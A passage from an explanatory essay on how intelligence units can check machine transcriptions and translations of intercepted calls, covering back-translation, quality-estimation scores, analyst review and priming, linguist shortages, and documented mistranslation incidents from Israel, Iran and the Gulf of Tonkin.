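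An earlier experiment used real machine translations and had more mixed results. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. After a first round without help, 35 physicians saw back-translations. The other 30 saw quality estimation software's ratings of whether each translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning.

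The labels improved the physicians' decisions overall, raising their score from 11.2 to 19.6 on a measure that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. The score of the group with back-translations hardly changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translations were much better at exposing dangerous errors. One sentence said that surgeons had drained the patient's knee, and bilingual physicians rated the error in its translation as a high clinical risk. With back-translations, 91% of the physicians withheld the translation, compared with 37% of those with labels. For a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%.

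Some of this success probably came from general suspicion of the translations. The back-translation group did worse than the other group on translations that were adequate. Back-translation can introduce errors of its own, and a physician who sees odd English cannot tell which step produced it. Withholding a good translation does little harm if an interpreter is available, but more at a hospital without one.

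The labels' errors were more worrying. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations could cause moderate to life-threatening harm, and the software labelled two of those nine as consistent with the original. In all, it gave that label to 14 translations, four of which were inadequate. Google Translate and quality estimation software have both changed since 2023, so these numbers do not measure how well current versions perform. They do show that a label that is usually right can still reassure readers about a translation that could cause harm.

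### Why back-translation does not suit an intercept

All the participants in these two experiments could read the original, so they knew what the sentence was supposed to say. The back-translation showed them roughly what the recipient would read. An operator with an intercept can read the English output but not the Persian original, so translating the output back gives him a second Persian text that he cannot read. Ki and colleagues state that back-translation would not be suitable for people who know only the language of the output.

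Translating the English into Persian and back does not reveal whether the first translation was right. If another program does this with the mistaken "Who is coming?" from the invented call, the operator gets "Who is coming?" again. The two English sentences match, but both are wrong because the mistake happened before the round trip started. The match shows only that the two later translations were consistent with each other.

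Software could compare the Persian back-translation with the Persian original for the operator. Mehandru and colleagues cite research in which automatic scores based on back-translation were a useful complement to other methods of estimating quality. But the comparison could fail in this call because *ki* ("who") and *key* ("when") are spelled the same. The translation program might turn "Who is coming?" back into the same letters as in the transcript, and the software would then report a perfect match.

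Other checks that people use across a language barrier also need a cooperative speaker. The clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed rephrased medical terms in simple words, watched the patient's face, and asked patients to repeat the plan back. Operators cannot do this with a caller who does not know they are listening.

Back-translation does suit an operator who writes to someone, for example to question a prisoner, because he wrote the original, as the physicians did. Even so, Ki and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which back-translations greatly increased people's confidence in a translation without helping them make better decisions.

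### Can a quality score settle a single message?

Quality estimation software compares the original with the translation and gives a score that an operator can read without knowing Persian. For a phone call, however, the "original" is usually the transcript rather than the audio. If the speech recogniser transcribes "goats" as "coats", a correct translation of "coats" can still get an excellent score.

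Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, measured how well such scores separate faulty translations from error-free ones. They used machine translations from the 2023 WMT competition, from Chinese into English and from English into German, in which professionals had marked any errors. Their main measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen faulty translation a worse score than a randomly chosen error-free one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

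The better systems for quality estimation scored between 0.66 and 0.83. They tended to do worse on the output of better translation systems. For Chinese into English, MetricX-23-QE scored 0.81 on translations by each of two weaker systems and 0.72 on those by the strongest. For English into German, GEMBA-MQM, which uses a large language model, scored 0.83 on the weakest system's translations and 0.69 on the strongest's. As translation improves, the remaining errors are apparently harder for software to find, as they are for people. Only one person marked the errors in each translation, so some of the software's apparent mistakes may have been the annotator's.

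Suppose software with an AUC of 0.72 for detecting faulty translations checks 1,000 messages, 100 of which are translated wrongly. If the scores of the faulty and the sound translations follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold low enough to flag 80 of the 100 faulty translations also flags about 456 of the 900 sound ones.

A flagged message then has about a 15% chance of being wrong (80 of 536), and an unflagged message about a 4% chance (20 of 464), compared with 10% for every message before the check. That change is too small to settle whether a particular translation is right. An operator who discarded every flagged message would lose 456 correct ones, and one who acted on every unflagged message would be misled about once in 23 times.

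The same score is much more useful for deciding which messages a language analyst should check first. If the analyst has time to check 200 of the 1,000 messages, a random selection would contain about 20 of the 100 errors, while the 200 messages with the worst scores would contain about 45.

Garland and Berger describe how to set the threshold. An organisation takes a sample of translations that people have already checked and sorts it from the worst score to the best. It marks the point where its reviewers would run out of time and counts the faulty translations after that point, which are the errors it would miss. It can also decide how many errors it is willing to miss and work out how many translations it must review. An intelligence unit could do this with the random sample it uses to measure its own error rate.

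Newer evaluations suggest that single messages are still difficult to judge. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at judging which translation system is better overall. On individual segments, they did worse than simpler measures that compare the output with a correct human translation, which an operator does not have. It was also still hard to locate errors accurately and to perform consistently across many languages.

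Research is moving closer to what an operator needs. The evaluation tasks at WMT (2026) focus on judging translation quality in context, which matters for messages that make sense only as part of a conversation. A new task this year is to detect error-free segments, which is close to identifying the messages an operator can accept as they stand. The conference takes place on 28 and 29 October 2026.

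IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026) tests software that judges the quality of speech translations, partly by scoring how well it picks the best of several translations of the same source. Such software could help a display put the better of two translations first, but even the best one available can be wrong.

### Adapting highlights, explanations and questions

The poor result for error highlights in the COVID-19 experiment may not apply to intercepts. The software coloured Spanish words, which participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the highlights were useless because they didn't show what the coloured words meant. An operator would see highlights on English words. If the software coloured "Who" in "Who is coming?", he would know which part of the message was in doubt.

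Highlighting possible errors is of limited use for intercepts because software is bad at finding them. Researchers measure this with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of real errors that the software marks with the share of its marks that are real errors. A perfect score is 1. Martindale and Carpuat report that the best systems for locating translation errors in a 2023 competition scored below 0.3. If such a system marked half of the real errors, no more than about one in five of its marks would be correct. An operator would probably soon ignore the highlights.

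*Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (Sible and Chiang, 2025) describes a tool that highlights words in the original rather than in the translation. It translates English into German for people who don't know German. For each English word, the tool calculates how much the probability of the whole translation would change if the word's internal representation changed slightly. It highlights words with a large effect and suggests replacements. In the sentence "Japan's official monitors confirm the blooming of the country's first cherry blossoms", it highlighted "blooming", which the system had wrongly translated as a verb, and suggested "flowering".

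The method's best F1 score was 0.19, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two older methods. These scores also depend on how accurately GPT-4o, a language model, labelled the mistranslated words. Replacing the word doesn't help with an intercept, because the operator cannot change what the caller said. But Sible and Chiang also plan to look up uncertain words in a dictionary, which could help. If the software marked the Persian word in the transcript and printed "who" and "when" beside it, the operator would get both a fluent translation and the information that Motrans already gives. Martindale and Carpuat make a similar suggestion about software that highlights phrases whose meaning differs between original and translation. That software's developers tested it on people who knew both languages.

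Explanations would need the least adaptation, since a language model can read the Persian and write its comments in English. In the COVID-19 experiment, explanations helped participants reject bad translations, but also led them to abandon correct decisions more often than the other checks did. Those participants could compare the explanation with an original they understood. An operator can't, so he may be easier to sway toward both right and wrong decisions. Current models may well find more errors than Llama 3, which is old by now, but better explanations can also be more persuasive when they are wrong. It would be prudent to have a different model write the explanation, since a model that misread the Persian once may misread it again.

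Ki and colleagues sketch how the question-and-answer table could work for people who know only the language of the output. Software would translate the original into the reader's language, write questions about that translation, and answer them from both that translation and the machine output. For an English-speaking operator, this translation would be another English translation of the Persian. The table would therefore compare two translations, as the intelligence analysts did, but would show only the points where they differ in substance.

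This might make a second translation more useful than simply showing it beside the first. Two translations of a long message nearly always differ in wording, and an operator has to read both to see whether any difference matters. A table could list each translation's answers to who is coming, when, where, how many and whether a sentence is negative, putting "fifteen" next to "fifty". Like any second translation, it would not reveal an error that both systems make. The matching answers would appear in orange and could falsely reassure the operator. Ki and colleagues leave testing this version to future research.

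The experiments with analysts, physicians and readers of COVID-19 guidance all used written text, not speech. If a speech recogniser mishears "goats" as "coats", two translation systems working from its transcript will both translate "coats", and a table comparing their translations would show no difference. To expose the error, a unit would need to run a second recogniser on the recording and translate its transcript separately. The operator could then see that one version of the call mentions coats and the other goats. It is an open question how often the two versions would differ on a noisy line, and whether operators would make good use of the differences.

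## Does review by a language analyst settle the matter?

A language analyst who has the recording can compare the English with what the speakers said, which none of these checks can do. In the invented call about a visitor, she would hear that the first man asked "when", not "who", and she would notice the pause before the answer. She would also notice a sentence the software had left out, a phrase it had added during a silence, or a switch to another language. If a word is inaudible, she can say so, whereas the software usually prints a guess.

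The analyst needs the original recording to do all this. If she receives only the Persian transcript and the English translation, she can correct the translation but cannot recover what was lost in transcription. Text messages don't have this problem, because the message is the original.

Review can fail even when the analyst has the audio. The Israeli army reportedly requires an Arabic speaker to check machine translations, but errors have reportedly got through. One likely reason for such failures is that reviewers usually read the machine's version before or while they listen, which can change what they hear.

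### How a suggested transcript changes what people hear

Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, studies unclear covert recordings that police use as evidence. *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (Fraser, 2018) used one minute of a covert recording from a murder trial. The police transcript contained the sentence "at the start we made a pact", which played a crucial part in the conviction, but later research showed that the transcription was wrong. Fraser recruited 76 native English speakers with average or better hearing. They knew nothing about the case when they first listened, as often as they liked, and wrote down what they heard.

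Their transcripts had little in common. In one part of the recording, 93% heard the word "money", but the words they wrote around it were about anything from a barbecue to a garden shed. Nobody wrote anything like the sentence about a pact.

Fraser then asked 37 of the listeners to find the phrase "Adelaide bank account". She had made it up because some syllables in the recording vaguely resembled it. Only one of the 76 had written the whole phrase before, though 19 had written "bank account". Now all 37 found it in the expected place; 25 said they definitely heard it and 12 said they thought they did. The other 39 listeners looked for the sentence about the pact, and 11 found it where the police had.

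Of the 30 people in the first group who wrote a second transcript, 24 included the full made-up phrase. The suggestion also affected another part of the recording, where the share of people who wrote "bank" rose from 3% to 37%. One wrong phrase in a machine transcript could therefore influence how an analyst hears the sentences around it.

*Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming* (Fraser and Kinoshita, 2021) reports an experiment using four seconds of heavy breathing from an emergency call in New Zealand. A police officer thought he heard the caller say "I shot the prick". Phonetics experts for the prosecution and the defence agreed that he was mistaken, and the jury, which never heard the passage, acquitted the caller of murder. None of the 50 students in the experiment heard the officer's phrase unprompted. About half accepted it after reading that some people heard it, and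 most of those were confident.

The students also received a second suggestion, "I can't breathe", which about a third had heard unprompted. Half of the students got this suggestion first, and 84% of them accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already seen the officer's phrase. The number who heard no words at all fell from 19 of the 50 at the start to six after both suggestions. An analyst's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has heard an unclear passage correctly.

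Correcting the transcript afterwards may not help much. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) tested 190 people with the same call. Many continued to hear the officer's phrase after seeing evidence against it, and the phrase affected their opinion of the caller's guilt. Cleaning up the audio is no safeguard either. The University of Melbourne's *Forensic audio in context* describes a documentary that claimed to reveal four incriminating phrases by "enhancing" a recording. Nobody heard the phrases in the original or the enhanced version until the researchers suggested them, and then some people did.

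All these listeners heard very poor audio in English, and none saw a machine transcript. A clear recording leaves much less room for suggestion. But unlike the listeners in the 2018 and 2021 experiments, an analyst may also know whom the police suspect and of what. Fraser argues that investigators seem to hear more in covert recordings because they know the case, not because they have listened many times.

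### How good is the machine's draft of a poor recording?

The software often suggests the wrong words when the audio is poor. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) reports a test of eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal. Four people spoke at different distances from a phone, sometimes over each other or over the instruments. Several systems had transcribed a clear recording almost perfectly, but the lowest word error rate on the rehearsal was 50%, from a June 2023 run of Whisper. One system, Sonix, transcribed a musician's question about a hand signal as "How are you gonna go through this with the High Court, huh?", which a detective expecting talk of a trial might well believe.

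A Whisper run from March 2023 produced only 21 of the 116 words, all correct. Later runs produced far more words and many more mistakes. The short transcript is of little use by itself, but it might be better for a reviewer because it contains no wrong words that could mislead them. Loakes recommends that people transcribe such recordings themselves. Newer systems would probably do better on the rehearsal, but this year's tests on Iraqi Arabic show that they can still fail on difficult speech.

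People also do badly on such recordings. When 40 people transcribed audio from the same rehearsal, the best 11 got between 50% and 62% of it right. If an analyst and the software disagree about a very noisy call, both may be wrong.

Automatic transcripts of better audio contain fewer errors, but some are hard to notice. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* reports an error rate of 10.3%, with wrong words making up about 60% of the errors. It also examines whether each wrong word made sense in context, since a reviewer could easily miss one that did. Lauren Harrington, in a thesis on transcripts for criminal cases, found that transcripts were worse with background noise and much worse with unfamiliar accents. She concludes that combinations of human and automatic transcription still need testing.

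### Why reviewers leave fluent errors in place

Reviewers of written text can reread the original as often as they like, but they still miss errors in a draft that reads well. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada had 28 Japanese students of English correct a neural translation of a Wikipedia text about Steve Jobs. He compared them with 43 students who had corrected an older statistical translation of the same text in 2014.

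The neural draft contained 10 major errors and the statistical draft 31. Students corrected 68% of the major errors in the neural draft and 77.7% of those in the statistical draft. Those who worked on the neural draft still left fewer major errors (3.2 on average, compared with 6.9) because it had far fewer to begin with. As with operators who trust a better system too much, a lower detection rate can accompany a better final result. But the two groups were different students in different years, and none was a professional translator.

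Yamada also cites a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes, in which people correctly revised 85% of the errors in machine translations. Errors that made the text less fluent became rarer, but a relatively high number of errors that changed the meaning remained, and these matter more in intelligence work.

Knowing the subject helps reviewers find errors too. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared corrections to English-to-French machine translations of 24 scientific abstracts about language technology. Researchers in that field corrected each translation, and so did members of a group of four translators, linguists, students and teachers. The table shows what happened to the errors in the machine translations and how many new ones each group introduced.

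| | Translators' group | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 194 | 255 |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 33 | 30 |
| Machine errors left untouched | 131 | 68 |
| New errors introduced | 26 | 33 |

The translators' group corrected 54% of the machine's errors and the experts 72%. However, the researchers had asked the experts to correct translations of their own publications where possible, so many knew what the author had meant, an advantage no analyst has with an intercepted call. The experts' remaining errors were also more often about meaning, including omissions, while the translators' group made more mistakes in terminology and grammar.

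Professional translators also miss serious errors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (*QE4PE*, 2025) had 24 professionals correct translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, for example by changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences". A quarter of the translators saw plain text, and the rest saw highlights on suspect words. Those with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of the planted errors, so those who saw plain text must have missed some.

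Most of the translators who worked with highlights said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several found them distracting. The results on the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help, so an agency that relies on its reviewers' opinions may discard a useful tool.

### Ways of organising the review

Fraser's experiments support having the analyst listen before she sees the machine's version, but listening first is not enough. In both experiments, all the listeners first heard the recording without a suggestion, and many still changed their minds when given one. The analyst also needs to write down what she hears and keep that version unchanged. In the murder recording, the initial transcripts would have exposed both false phrases, because only one of the 76 listeners had written the first phrase and none had written the second. If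 the analyst hears a new word after reading the machine's version, she can record it as a later addition so that the operator can give it less weight.

It is harder to decide how much the analyst should know beforehand. Minder's results favour a reviewer who knows the subject, while Fraser's suggest that expectations can make a listener hear words that are not in a noisy recording. Knowledge of the subject can be partly separated from knowledge of the case. An analyst who knows the ordinary names for weapons and vehicles is better prepared to recognise them, but she does not need to know on first listening that the caller is suspected of delivering weapons on Friday. A colleague can tell her that afterwards, when it may help to explain an odd phrase.

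A second analyst can work on the same recording without seeing the first one's version. If each misses 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Comparing their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors neither has found. Suppose the first analyst finds 20 errors in a batch of translations and the second finds 15, including 12 that the first also found. The second found 12 of the first analyst's 20, or 60%. If the second also found 60% of all the errors, there were about 25 in total. The two found 23 between them, so about two remain.

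That estimate is too low if the same fluent errors fool both. Agreement also doesn't prove that a transcript is correct. A quarter of Fraser's listeners independently wrote "bank account", but she does not accept that the speaker said it. Disagreements are more informative because they show the operator which words the audio does not clearly support. The second reviewer could also be a machine. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) found that people and a language model both reduced the number of errors when they corrected translations, and had complementary strengths.

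Checking only the decisive words saves time, but the analyst has to start from the original, because if the software has dropped "not" from the English, there is no suspicious word to check. She could listen for the answers to a few questions, such as who will act, when, where, and whether the speaker said something would or would not happen. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), which examined AI translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, gives some guidance on what to look for. The most important errors it identified included omissions, additions, lost negations, mistranslated specialist terms and confusion about who did what.

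Software can help choose which translations to check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of language models to flag errors in translations from Pali. The panel caught 93.4% of the major errors that the study's author had marked, but it also flagged many translations that the author considered valid. Those extra flags may be acceptable when an analyst can look at each flagged passage, but scripture is much cleaner material than a phone call.

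A unit can measure how well review catches errors through random audits or planted errors. An audit uses a random sample, like the one that measures the software's error rate, but draws it from messages that have already passed review. It covers every kind of error, including ones that nobody thought of, but needs a large sample. Planted errors give a quicker answer because the unit knows where they are.

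Thirteen planted errors, the number Sarti and colleagues used, are too few to judge one analyst. If she finds nine of them, her observed detection rate is 69%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 87%. If she found 69 of 100, the range would narrow to between 59% and 77%. The planted errors also have to resemble the software's real ones, and the unit must remove any that the analyst misses before the text reaches an operator.

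Listening first has the most direct experimental support of these arrangements, and planted errors have shown that professionals miss mistakes. The argument for two separate reviewers and random audits rests mainly on statistics. An agency could test both on its own recordings.

### Too few people to review

All these arrangements take more of the analyst's time. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to compare a message with its recording, or 20 minutes in total if they write a fresh transcript first. For the unit with 10,000 messages a month, the first method would take about 830 hours a month and the second about 3,300. If each analyst has 150 hours a month for this work, the unit would need about six analysts for the first method and 22 for the second.

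The unit has time for the careful review if it reviews only messages that might lead to action. Reviewing the 68 messages that appeared to mention weapons would take about 23 hours, or three working days a month. That would expose most of the 50 false mentions, but it would not recover the two real ones that the software lost, because no analyst would listen to those messages.

*The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (June 2026), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, argues that Britain and the United States have far too few military linguists. It reports that fewer than 500 people in Britain's armed forces had professional working proficiency in 2016, and that only three of eight active-duty US Army special operations formations met their language target in 2023. These figures are second-hand, and recent ones are hard to find, according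 to the article. They also describe soldiers with language skills, so they do not show how many people are available to review intercepts.

The supply of linguists is likely to shrink further, according to the article. It cites a 2025 statement about possible reforms to the Defense Language Institute, the US military's language school, including "significant" budget cuts. It also reports that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill closed its six area-studies centres in 2026. Agencies can recruit native speakers, but many fail security vetting because they have family abroad, and few civilians want to work in a war zone. Some trained linguists do other work, and a US Army Arabic linguist in Iraq recalled that half of his team had learned Korean.

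The same shortage is also an argument for relying on machines. When no analyst is available, the choice is usually between an unreviewed translation and none, and without a translation a warning of an ambush may go unread. Training a linguist takes far longer than a patrol commander can wait. Software can also translate more than any realistic number of recruits could, and even the Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts that it beats people on quantity, speed and cost.

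The article denies that machines can match linguists on quality. Its objections include hallucinations, poor recognition of accents, and a lack of training data for languages such as Swahili. It also argues that correcting machine translations takes too long for a fast-moving campaign. Some of its other objections matter little for intercepts. For example, a suspect's hand gesture may help an interrogator, but neither a linguist nor a machine can see one in a phone call. The best system in last year's translation competition often equalled or beat professionals, which contradicts the article's general claim about quality, at least for public written text.

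The objection about rare languages is harder to answer. A language with few speakers in an army's home country may also have little text for training software, so the software can be least reliable for the languages with the fewest analysts. A unit working with such a language can still use the software to decide which recordings a distant analyst should hear first, but it has little basis for treating the output as a finished translation.

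The article also quotes the head of the Israeli Intelligence Corps' language school, who said in 2025 that the war in Gaza had shown "how wrong it was to believe that technology can replace human beings" in language work. The head of a language school has an interest in saying so, but the army was planning to enlist more people for this work.

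## What has happened when people acted on machine output?

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that software had mistranslated. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that no officer who knew Arabic had read the post before the arrest. Cases from Gaza, Lebanon and the 2026 war with Iran involve much more serious actions, but there is less evidence about them, and most of it comes from anonymous officials.

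### An arrest over "good morning"

A man who worked in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, posted a photograph of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with a one-word Arabic caption. The Guardian's *Facebook translates 'good morning' into 'attack them', leading to arrest* (2017) reports that the word was *yusbihuhum*, which means "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

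Police arrested him later that day and questioned him for several hours. They realised their mistake only during the interrogation and then let him go, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017).

The photograph helps explain why the police believed the translation. Attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before, and the police assumed he meant to do the same. But the picture made the translation more believable without making it much more likely to be right, because a man who works on a building site may well be photographed beside a bulldozer, whatever he is planning. He was also smiling and holding a coffee and a cigarette, which suits a morning greeting better than a threat.

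It is still unclear how the software arrived at "attack them". Readers of *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, explained that the word literally means "may He make them spend the morning" and is short for a colloquial blessing. One reader suggested that the software had mistaken one letter for another, which would give "slaughter them". Another pointed out that dropping a letter gives a verb that can mean "hurt". A third found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack by morning", that is not used in everyday speech. Any of these mistakes would be plausible in a system trained on little colloquial Arabic.

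A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest, on suspicion of incitement, and the release. Facebook apologised and said its systems had misinterpreted the post. Haaretz reported that no Arabic speaker had read the post, but the police would neither confirm nor deny its account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

If Haaretz is right, the officers skipped an unusually easy check. The post was on Facebook, so they had the original wording and could have shown it to any colleague who read Arabic. One Language Log reader said people might learn "good morning" in the first week of a language course.

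### Translated calls in Gaza and Lebanon

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) uses internal company data to show that the Israeli army has used transcription and translation software heavily since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In March 2024, the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times as high as before the attack. An intelligence officer told the reporters that the army uses Microsoft's Azure platform to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. The army can then compare the results with its own targeting systems.

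An Associated Press investigation describes an error made by software translating Arabic into Hebrew. The Arabic word for "payment" is also the word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying the translation initially missed the mistake. An intelligence officer who happened to be there caught it. He said the error could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists.

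A reviewer could easily miss this error. "Grip" is one of the word's meanings, so a dictionary would have confirmed the translation. Only the rest of the conversation could show that the speakers meant money, and a reviewer who had already read about a weapon might have thought the rest fitted that reading well enough.

The same article reports that an intelligence officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. It does not specify how many there were, or whether the army attacked anyone because of them. The internal data supports the reports of heavy use, but the report of errors relies on an anonymous source.

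The army told the Associated Press that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped to minimise civilian casualties. It also said that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic. The officer's account doesn't contradict this, since the tools may well reduce errors overall even if reviewers miss some. But the army gave no error rates and declined to answer detailed questions about the commercial products it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how many errors reviewers miss.

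The pace of the work makes thorough review harder. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer in the Israeli army, said a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, and that the army now approves hundreds a week. A person's profile shows whom he called and when, but listening to the original audio takes an extra step. Mimran also thought some people might be afraid of contradicting the machine and being wrong.

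An officer who knows Arabic and opens the original can catch errors other than mistranslations. In another case, the system treated a list of secondary-school students as potential militants. Its evidence was a spreadsheet called "finals" in Arabic, which it had attached to several people's profiles. An officer opened the spreadsheet and found an exam list with at least 1,000 names. He said the profiles contained no other incriminating evidence.

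When a strike kills people by mistake, the public may never learn which step caused the error. In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said AI had probably picked out a house, other intelligence could have placed a person there, and people then decided to strike. He said any of these steps could have introduced the error. None of the sources attributes the error to a translation. The army denied using AI during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

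### A language model trained on intercepted calls

Israel has tried to improve its software by training it on intercepts. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, has built a large language model from about 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by recording Palestinians' conversations. An intelligence officer who led the project said in a public lecture that existing models could process only standard Arabic, not spoken dialects. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun to use it.

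This could well make the output more accurate, since the internet has hardly any transcripts of private calls for a model to learn from. Human rights groups object that the army is using the private conversations of people it does not suspect of anything to build a tool that may later lead it to suspect them. When a model answers questions about a person from many calls at once, it may also be harder to trace an answer to a particular call and translation.

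Smaller models already transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. According to +972 Magazine's sources, commanders in the West Bank can read the translations without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres, and can use them to choose suspects to arrest. That seems to conflict with the rule that an Arabic speaker reviews every translated call. The army may apply the rule to strikes but not to arrests, or people may not always follow it. The army told the magazine only that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy.

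The sources considered the number of arrests a more pressing problem than the accuracy of the models. A vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, in which a person is imprisoned for six months without charge or trial. The term can be extended, and the authorities do not disclose the evidence. The construction worker with the bulldozer could clear up the error because the police questioned him about his post, but a detainee who never learns which sentence the software attributed to him can't explain what he really said.

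### The war with Iran

During the 2026 war with Iran, a machine-written report brought soldiers close to acting on false information. The incident is among the war's best documented failures, none of which are mistranslations. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN report, citing four anonymous sources, that an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

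The analyst then had AI rewrite the findings in the standard intelligence report format and circulated the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

The published account doesn't indicate whether any of the signals intelligence was in a foreign language. The second use of AI is more relevant to intercepts. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer on a colleague's screen might have asked where it came from, but the same answer laid out as an official report looked as if analysts had already written and checked it.

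The war also shows how readily people blame AI for an error it did not make. Critics suspected AI after an American missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts instead. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019 but entered the note in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. Neither account involves decoding an intercept.

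*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of AI. The number of these targets that depended on translated intercepts is not public. If each had depended on one message, and a language analyst needed five minutes to compare it with the recording, the checks would have taken about 83 hours of work, which eleven people could do in one eight-hour shift. With 30 messages per target, checking would take about 2,500 hours, or more than 300 people working one shift. So a high pace does not rule out checking, but the unit would have to know which few messages each target depends on.

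### Two errors by human translators

People make the same kinds of mistake without software. In 2004, US prosecutors charged Yassin Aref, an imam in Albany, New York, after a sting operation. They accused him of aiding an informant who had pretended to be part of a plot to buy a missile and kill a Pakistani diplomat. The prosecutors also had a notebook from an alleged terrorist camp in Iraq that listed Aref's name, former address and phone number. The notebook was captured rather than intercepted, but the prosecutors still depended on a translation of a text they could not read.

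*Mistranslation in Terror Case Brings a Review*, in The New York Sun, reports that the Defense Department translated a word in Arabic script before Aref's name as "commander". The judge refused to release Aref and his co-defendant, partly because of that word. He recognised that the translation might be wrong but still relied on it. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2004), a partisan outlet that quotes from the hearing, he said that the evidence, "if true," carried significant weight.

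The error came out when FBI translators obtained a copy of the original entry. They concluded that the word was Kurdish, not Arabic, and meant "brother", according to CBS News. Other Kurdish speakers said it could also mean "mister". The mistake is well documented because prosecutors admitted it in a letter to the judge. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Admits It Erred in Albany Terror Case* (2004) reports that they maintained their case was still strong. The two men later got bail, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lost in Arabic translation*.

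The first translator had apparently misidentified the language because of its script. Several languages share the Arabic script, so translation software that has to detect a text's language can make the same mistake, which then affects every later step.

In 1964, doubtful translations helped convince the US government that North Vietnamese boats had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Hanyok (2001), an NSA historian, reviewed the intercepts in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* and concluded that the attack never happened.

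North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox, on 2 August 1964. On 4 August, staff at an American listening post at Phu Bai in South Vietnam intercepted the first part of a message about three boats. They translated it as an order to prepare for military operations that night, and sent an urgent warning of a possible attack on American destroyers. But the message named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase they translated as "military operations", *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or movement, which for a boat would be a voyage.

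A second American station, at San Miguel in the Philippines, translated the same message as being about refuelling. That was much closer to the truth, because the boats spent the night salvaging two vessels damaged in the earlier battle. Comparing the two versions would have shown that the message's meaning was in doubt, and a second machine translation can do the same. But San Miguel treated its report as less urgent and issued it about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting.

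Captain Herrick, who commanded the destroyers, did not know that the warning was an interpretation. When fast-moving objects appeared on the radar, the ships opened fire, and one of them fired over 300 rounds. Pilots overhead saw the destroyers' wakes but no boats. Within an hour after the shooting ended, Herrick reported many doubts about what had happened.

Another intercept then seemed to settle the matter. San Miguel had translated part of it as a report that the North Vietnamese had sacrificed two comrades, but NSA headquarters issued a version in which they had "sacrificed two ships". Headquarters had probably also combined two separate messages, which made the text look like a report on the battle. The time on the message should have raised doubts, because a communications centre had prepared it for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Before that, somebody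 had to write the original report, encipher it by hand and send it through another station, so its author probably wrote it before the shooting or just as it began. Hanyok thinks the two comrades were casualties of 2 August.

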